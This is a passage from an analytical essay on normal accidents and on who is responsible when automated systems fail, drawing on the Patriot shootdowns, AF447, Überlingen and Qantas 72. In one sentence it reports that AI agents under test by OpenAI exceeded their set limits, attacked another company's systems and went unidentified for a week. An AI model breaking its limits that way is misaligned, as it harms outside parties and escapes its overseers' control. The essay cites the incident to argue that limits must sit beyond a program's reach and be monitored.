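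Both writers call these normal accidents. The second fits the description well, because interference, a mode setting, an ambiguous order and a seeker with no target to find combined in a way that nobody seems to have imagined. The safeguard failed too, because the order that ended the second look was also the order to shoot. Scharre adds that the number of opportunities made even very unlikely errors probable. With 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition sorties, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two shootdowns are a tiny fraction of those possible encounters, but 18 per cent of the 11 times that Patriots engaged a target.

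The first accident fits less well. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system performed very poorly and that many training exercises had already shown this. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

Hawley's experience casts doubt on the claim that nobody could have foreseen the shootdowns. A psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the Patriot since the late 1970s, he wrote a paper in 1992 warning the Army about automatic mode. More than a decade later, one of the lead specialists on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Yet Hawley also says that such accidents are inevitable given the system's characteristics. The two positions are compatible because he thinks specialists like him can predict quite accurately what kinds of mistakes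 people will make with a given machine, but not when or how often.

That distinction matters a great deal to the sceptical argument. Almost every accident is unforeseen if the word means only that nobody predicted the exact sequence, so calling an accident unforeseen does little to show that nobody could have controlled it. Neither shootdown was clearly unforeseen in the stronger sense that nobody predicted the kind of error. People who know only the kind of error can still guard against it, for example by making sure that a crew cannot fire a weapon merely by preparing to fire.

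### Why it happened, and what would have helped

Explanations of the shootdowns disagree about when somebody could have exercised control. Hawley looks mainly at the years before the war. The Army left the 1991 Gulf War pleased with the Patriot, trusted it too much, and then gave it less experienced crews with less training. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit by mistake. The Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, and its operators had few chances to influence an automatic engagement. Official rules required "positive human control", but in Hawley's experience the Army considered the mere presence of a person at the console enough to meet that requirement.

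He concludes that a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He would train crews on hard cases rather than drills, and teach them when to distrust the weapon. But he doubts that even good training is enough, because people are bad at supervising machines.

Bode and Watts put more weight on that doubt. In their view, machines have taken over so many tasks that the operators' remaining role is minimal yet impossibly complex. Training is necessary, but it cannot give people more time or make a complicated system transparent. On this account, even very good Patriot crews would have struggled, and the remedy is to restrict what the machine does.

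Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that both Normal Accident Theory and the high reliability school begin too late, after a military already has the system, and he looks instead at how the software is developed. American weapons software has usually gone through fixed stages from requirements to testing, and the soldiers who will use it have had a say only near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding quotes Hawley's recollection of an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, which the Army fielded anyway because it had already spent the money.

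An earlier Patriot failure supports Ding more directly than the shootdowns do. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's computer had run for a long time without a restart, which made its timing less precise. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. As Ding says, this accident was not "normal". Anyone who asked the crews how they used the machine could have discovered the problem.

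The three explanations are harder to choose between for the 2003 shootdowns, because bad software requirements, thin training and an unworkable job could all have contributed, and each makes the others worse. Hawley's explanation has the advantage that he gave it before the shootdowns. But he reports that software tests after the Army's reforms still produced similar incidents, especially when events departed from the script. That could mean that the reforms did not go far enough, as he thinks, or that people cannot do the job, as Bode and Watts would expect.

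The shootdowns also test the replies to the sceptic. People were able to limit the damage after the second shootdown. The Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and no Patriot fired again during the campaign. The Air Force did not need a full explanation of either accident to give this order. Scharre seems right to argue that a Patriot that people were unable to stop could have kept shooting down friendly aircraft, because the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss were likely to recur.

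The stop, however, came only after a second shootdown, nine days after the first and despite a precaution taken in between. The order also effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. It did no harm only because, as Hawley says, there were luckily no more missiles to shoot at.

Scharre thinks people have a further advantage over machines, because thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at the same time. The Patriot crews are a reason for caution, since the Army's own investigators criticised their training by rote and a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley says such drills make operators brittle in the same sense as the software, unable to cope with unusual cases. Training can make people respond so similarly that they no longer protect an organisation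 against a shared fault.

### Software that learns, spreads and interacts

The Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, so an engineer could in principle have worked out what it would do. This is harder with machine learning. UNIDIR explains that such a system gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, and that even the people running it don't fully understand what it has learned. In 2016 it said that the methods for inspecting what a system had learned were crude, and that nobody could formally prove how the system would behave. Scharre describes an experiment from the same period in which image-recognition software identified patterns that look like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. No person would make these errors, so an operator would have had little chance of guessing when to expect them.

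This most weakens the reply that places control with designers. Before Three Mile Island, two engineers had described how the pressurizer level could mislead a crew. With a learned system, there may be nobody able to give such a warning. The tracing condition is harder to meet for the same reason. Wood excludes weapons that go on learning while in use, because his argument assumes that people have ultimate control over the program. The exclusion is sensible but leaves part of the problem, since a system that stopped learning before deployment can still be opaque. Testers can nevertheless discover the kinds of mistake it makes, which is the sort of knowledge Hawley had about the Patriot.

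Copying makes the fleet calculation more important because a developer can run the same model in thousands of places, and a fault in one copy is a fault in all of them. One correction can also repair every copy, much as Airbus fixed its whole fleet by changing one filter after Qantas 72. But the correction comes after the first failure, when all the copies may already have been exposed to the same conditions. A developer could reduce the risk by using different models for the same task or by releasing a new one gradually, but would lose some of the savings that make copying attractive.

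Physical and financial limits should be more reliable, because they don't depend on knowing why the software does what it does. A program that can spend only a hundred pounds will not lose a million, whatever it has learned. But a capable program may find a way around its limits, a risk that shipowners don't face with lifeboats. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond the limits set for them and attacked another company's systems. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not identify them as the likely source until a week later. These limits therefore have to be outside the program's reach, and somebody has to monitor whether they are working.

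Programs written by different people can also affect each other in ways that nobody could have tested. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes. The official investigation found that one automated program had sold share-index futures unusually fast and that high-speed trading programs had reacted to it. Five years later, the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an official said he was at least significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined. Rival traders don't show each other their programs, so nobody could have examined the combination beforehand, and people were far too slow to follow it as it happened.

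Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which suspend trading automatically when a price falls too fast. They work even if investigators never agree on what caused the fall, and more than a thousand of them tripped on one day in August 2015. They depend on someone having authority over all the competing programs and on a pause doing relatively little harm, and markets meet both conditions. Scharre points out that no such authority exists in war, so each military would have to build circuit breakers for its own weapons. It would also have to decide when to use them against an enemy who may be trying to trip them, even though shutting down a battery to protect friendly aircraft also stops it from firing at missiles.

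## Who is responsible after a normal accident

People deserve blame for an accident only if they could have known about the danger and could have done something about it. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under compulsion or in ignorance, unless they had brought the ignorance on themselves, for example by getting drunk.

On this principle, whether anyone is to blame for a normal accident depends on how specifically they had to foresee it. If they had to foresee the particular accident, nobody seems to be to blame, since nobody did. But a drunk driver cannot know which pedestrian he will hit, and nobody thinks this excuses him, because he could have known that driving drunk might kill someone. If being able to foresee the kind of harm is enough for blame, the principle excuses only people who had no reason to expect that kind of harm or who took reasonable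 precautions against it.

People also differ in what they could have known. At Three Mile Island, the crew's training gave them little reason to distrust the water level in the pressurizer, but the manufacturer had Kelley's memo. Under the principle, the manufacturer therefore deserves more of the blame, but most of the public blame fell on the operators.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation even if nobody intended this.

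Three Mile Island is one of her two main cases. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it "primarily on human error". Early coverage relied on statements from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the NRC. The Kemeny Commission later described failures throughout the system, yet wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. In a 1999 television documentary, a journalist still said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps on.

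The Commission's sentence about "human failures" is less damning in context, because the Commission went straight on to find problems with the plant's management and the regulator as well as the operators. But Elish is still right that when people hear "human error", they usually think of the operator, not the designer.

She also makes the operators look slightly more helpless than they were. She writes that no indicator in the control room showed that the emergency feedwater valves were shut, but the panel had lights for them. This error does not refute her argument, because an operator can have some control and still receive far more blame than that control justifies.

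Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The manufacturer took the blame. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, the technicians' only sign of a malfunction was their patients' pain, and the machine had plainly failed to do what its designers intended. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and no single machine is obviously defective. Many normal accidents are like that because they arise from combinations of small faults. However, Elish chose her cases to illustrate the concept, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame.

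### Autopilots in court

In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), a history of American autopilot litigation, Elish and Tim Hwang had already found that responsibility stayed with pilots as control moved to machines over a century of flying. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), for example, a case about a mid-air collision, a federal court held that the people in charge of an aircraft on autopilot still had to keep a proper lookout. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish reports that courts have consistently treated this as settling who is liable.

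Certification strengthens the effect. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have malfunctioned. Boeing's assumption that 737 MAX pilots would respond within four seconds worked in much the same way.

The litigation is weaker evidence of unfairness than it appears, because a court that finds a pilot negligent usually makes the pilot's employer pay. In *Brouse* the defendant was the United States government. Calling an accident "pilot error" may thus be a way for victims to get compensation from an organisation with money. The label can still do harm if it leads people to retrain pilots when they should redesign the cockpit. In 1974 Jerome Lederer, a leading accident investigator, proposed replacing it with narrower categories,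 such as errors induced by the aircraft's design.

### Air France and Airbus on trial

Elish's other main case is the crash of Air France 447, because American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. The pilots were dead, so the French courts had to consider the companies instead. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but the Paris Court of Appeal revived it in 2021 and sent Air France and Airbus to trial for involuntary manslaughter (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

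Under French criminal law, the causal link between a fault and a death may be direct or indirect, but it must be certain, and a court that doubts it must acquit. *Dommage corporel et droit pénal* (2023), a Conseil national des barreaux presentation for lawyers on medical cases, explains this rule.

The trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023, although it found both negligent. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports that Airbus had failed to replace the type of speed probe involved in earlier incidents, and had not connected the airlines' separate reports to recognise a wider danger. Air France had failed to remind its pilots of those incidents. The judge said "a probable causal link" was not enough for a conviction, though the companies remained liable under civil law for the damage.

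This reasoning is respectable, because a better-informed crew might have pulled the nose up anyway. But it favours defendants when many small failings contributed to an accident. Suppose that companies omitted four precautions, each of which had an independent one-in-two chance of saving the flight. The chance that at least one would have worked is

1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 0.94

or 94 per cent. A court that considers the omissions one at a time will find only an even chance for each, and may convict nobody.

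Prosecutors had themselves asked for an acquittal at the trial, but then appealed. On 21 May 2026, after a two-month hearing the previous autumn, the Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Cour d’appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) sets out the faults it found:

- Airbus had not provided a cockpit message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds.
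- It had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall like this one.
- It had classed the failure as "major". A "hazardous" rating would have allowed regulators to order changes in training and ground the aircraft.
- It had been slow to inform the airlines.
- Air France had not trained its crews for the situation.
- It had mishandled its own crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

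The court held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that made the deaths possible. It rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes had broken the causal chain. The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of events in which the pilots acted, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*.

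The Court of Appeal attributed the pilots' errors partly to the companies' failings. Research on how people take over from automation supports this view. But the court went further than it needed to when it called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The pilots contributed to the crash, even if they do not deserve blame.

Both sets of judges relied on dangers that the companies knew about or should have recognised. According to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026), Air France's representative said during the appeal that the airline could have provided high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary". A sincere belief excuses a company only if it is also reasonable, and the crews' reports had given Air France grounds to doubt its belief. The part of the crash most like a normal accident was the stall warning's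 silence. The court did not list that silence among the faults, so the convictions do not punish anyone for failing to foresee it.

Airbus and Air France have announced appeals against their manslaughter convictions to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Airbus argues in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier position. A lawyer for the families said that another full retrial was possible, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). No ruling on the appeals had been reported by early October 2026.

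In a similar case, on 28 September 2026, a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter over the 2014 crash of a flight it operated for Air Algérie, and imposed the maximum fine (allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026)). Ice had affected the aircraft because its anti-icing system was off. The court rejected some of the prosecution's arguments about training, but found that nobody had properly checked the captain's skills and that the crew had not flown enough refresher flights after a period of inactivity. HotNews.ro's *O companie aviatică din Europa găsită vinovată pentru omor din culpă* gives these details and notes that this ruling is not final either.

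### The convictions after Überlingen

Switzerland had no criminal liability for companies when the two aircraft collided in 2002, so prosecutors charged eight employees of Skyguide, the air traffic control company, with negligent manslaughter. The controller who had been working alone that night was not among them because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed him at his home in 2004. At the trial, several defendants blamed the dead controller (Swissinfo's *Skyguide trial hears testimonies*).

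The court rejected that excuse. On 4 September 2007 it gave three managers suspended one-year prison sentences and fined the leader of the maintenance project. According to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007), it blamed the managers for tolerating the practice of leaving one controller on duty at night, which the judge called "completely against air traffic security principles". The managers had also known that maintenance would make the controller's work harder that night. Skyguide's main telephone connection was out of order, and nobody had told the neighbouring control centres. German controllers saw the danger and tried to warn him but could not get through, according to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty*.

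The court acquitted the other four defendants, partly because working with a single controller was common practice when traffic was light, according to *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, an account of the proceedings. Yet the court condemned the same practice when it convicted the managers. The verdicts are consistent if the managers could have changed the practice and the other four could only work within it. Responsibility would then match authority, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say it should.

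Prosecutors did not charge the head of Skyguide, on the grounds that he was unaware of the conditions in the organisation and not directly responsible for them. Applying the knowledge principle this way rewards executives for not finding out about such conditions. An executive's job includes knowing whether the night shift is safe, so the better test is what he should have known.

Skyguide's interim chief executive attributed the collision mainly to "systemic causes" in how people, technology and procedures interacted. That may be true, but it does not clear the managers, who had shaped the system. The judge said that none of the accused could excuse themselves by arguing that someone else might have prevented the disaster, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*.

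### When everyone acted reasonably

Both prosecutions concerned accidents that involved fault. The dives of Qantas 72, in which false sensor data got past the filter meant to stop it, are a better test of who is responsible when no one is at fault. A court might find some negligence in the design, but we can suppose that everyone involved acted reasonably.

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people can be responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers of a learning machine cannot do this even in principle, so holding them responsible would be unjust. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions.

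Matthias's responsibility gap is narrower than he suggests. His reasoning about learning machines seems to apply also to the Qantas computers, which did not learn but did something nobody predicted. Yet their designers knew that false data might make the aircraft dive, which is why they built the filter. They escape blame because they took reasonable care, not because they were ignorant. Likewise, the makers of a learning machine may know that it will sometimes act unpredictably, and they can deserve blame for releasing it without adequate limits.

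Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps, which can occur separately:

| Gap | What is missing | Qantas 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody does |
| Moral accountability | People who understand their own part and can explain it to others | The crew and engineers could explain theirs |
| Public accountability | An explanation that institutions owe the public | Investigators published one, though they never found what set off the false data |
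| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to meet it | Airbus redesigned the filter |

Only the culpability gap is fully open here, and it is not obviously a defect, because nobody should be blamed if nobody did wrong. The other gaps would have been more worrying, since they would have left passengers without an explanation or a remedy.

The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson applied the phrase to government in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum extended it to computing in 1996, with the Therac-25 as an example. Often each person did something slightly wrong, and the difficulty is finding out who did what. The Swiss judge's remark is a good answer to that version of the problem, because a person who is slightly to blame is still to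 blame when others are too.

Adding up individuals' shares of blame doesn't help with Qantas 72, where no individual has a share. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be to blame even when none of its members is, for example because its departments never compare what they know. A company that lost warnings between departments could plausibly be blamed on these grounds. But if Airbus was also organised reasonably, it is as blameless as its engineers.

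Another view traces responsibility back to the people who chose to build or run the system. It resembles the tracing condition, and its usual example is also the drunk driver. But the driver was wrong to drink, whereas Airbus's choice of hard limits probably prevents more harm than it causes, even though Airbus knew its computers would occasionally make errors. Tracing makes Airbus answerable for the dives, but it would make Airbus blameworthy only if the original decision was wrong. Anyone who agrees with Perrow that nuclear power is too dangerous to run can therefore blame the people who keep it running for a meltdown, even if no operator or engineer made a mistake.

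### What remains without fault

Even when nobody is to blame, people may still have duties towards the victims and the public. It helps to separate four things that "responsible" can mean:

| | What it involves | Does it require fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Others may condemn or punish the person | Yes |
| Liability | The law makes someone bear the cost | Only if the law says so |
| Duty to explain | Someone has to find out and report what happened | No |
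| Duty to repair | Someone has to help the victims and correct the system | No |

Liability without fault is common in dangerous industries. Under the Montreal Convention, which governs most international flights, an airline must compensate injured passengers or the families of the dead for proven losses up to roughly $200,000 each, even if it took every precaution. In many countries, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for an accident even if nobody proves negligence. Japanese courts acquitted former executives of the company that ran the Fukushima plant, but the company paid enormous sums in compensation for the disaster.

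Although Germany did not run the control room involved in the 2002 Überlingen collision, a court in Constance held the German state responsible because it had never validly transferred the task of securing its airspace to Switzerland (DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006)).

This kind of liability suits normal accidents well because victims do not have to find a culprit who may not exist, and companies that profit from a complex system have a reason to make it simpler. A low limit on compensation weakens that incentive. Money may not be what victims want most, however. After the 2023 acquittal, the families' lawyer complained that the companies were "responsible, but not guilty", when the families had been waiting to hear "guilty". If an accident really was nobody's fault, a court cannot honestly find anyone guilty.

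The duty to explain can conflict with blame, because people who fear prosecution have reason to keep quiet. International rules therefore make prevention the sole purpose of an air accident investigation and keep it separate from apportioning blame. The duty to repair limits how long ignorance can serve as an excuse. Once investigators have explained an accident, people who run similar systems know about the danger and can deserve blame if the same thing happens again. Babcock & Wilcox had that knowledge before Three Mile Island, from the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

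### Whether sparing operators makes them careless

One objection is that operators who need not fear punishment will take less care. Other people lose their jobs or go to prison for fatal carelessness, and it seems unfair to exempt pilots and controllers because their machines are complicated. The supervisors at Buncefield did not always log it when the gauge stuck, and a threat of discipline might have made them do so.

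Punishment can deter choices such as skipping a check, but it has much less effect on honest misjudgements, which nobody chooses. Pilots, unlike controllers or managers, are on board and so already have the strongest reason to avoid a crash. The threat of punishment also encourages people to hide mistakes that others could learn from.

The aviation industry learned this from a crash near Washington in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Charles Billings helped set up. Pilots, controllers and others describe their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally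 waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days.

A simple calculation shows why the number of reports matters. Suppose that a hazard causes five harmless incidents before it kills anyone, and that crews report each one independently with probability *s*. The chance that at least one report arrives in time is

1 − (1 − *s*)^5

This is about 23 per cent if crews report one incident in 20, and 97 per cent if they report half. Protection from punishment seems to increase reporting. After Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting in 2001, reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic service. Many were probably minor, and the increase does not by itself show that flying became safer.

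The American system gives no protection for crimes or accidents, and European rules exclude gross negligence and deliberate violations. The objection therefore succeeds against a blanket amnesty, but not against protection for honest mistakes. Drawing the line can still take years. SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, describes a controller whom a court finally acquitted more than eight years after an incident. The airport and the air traffic service made 21 changes after the incident without needing a conviction.

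Confidential reporting is useful only if someone acts on the reports. Air France crews had reported frozen probes, and the Court of Appeal convicted the airline partly because it had handled those reports badly. Companies could respond by collecting fewer reports, since each one may later become evidence against them. Regulators can counter this by requiring companies to collect reports and by treating a failure to look for problems as a fault in itself.
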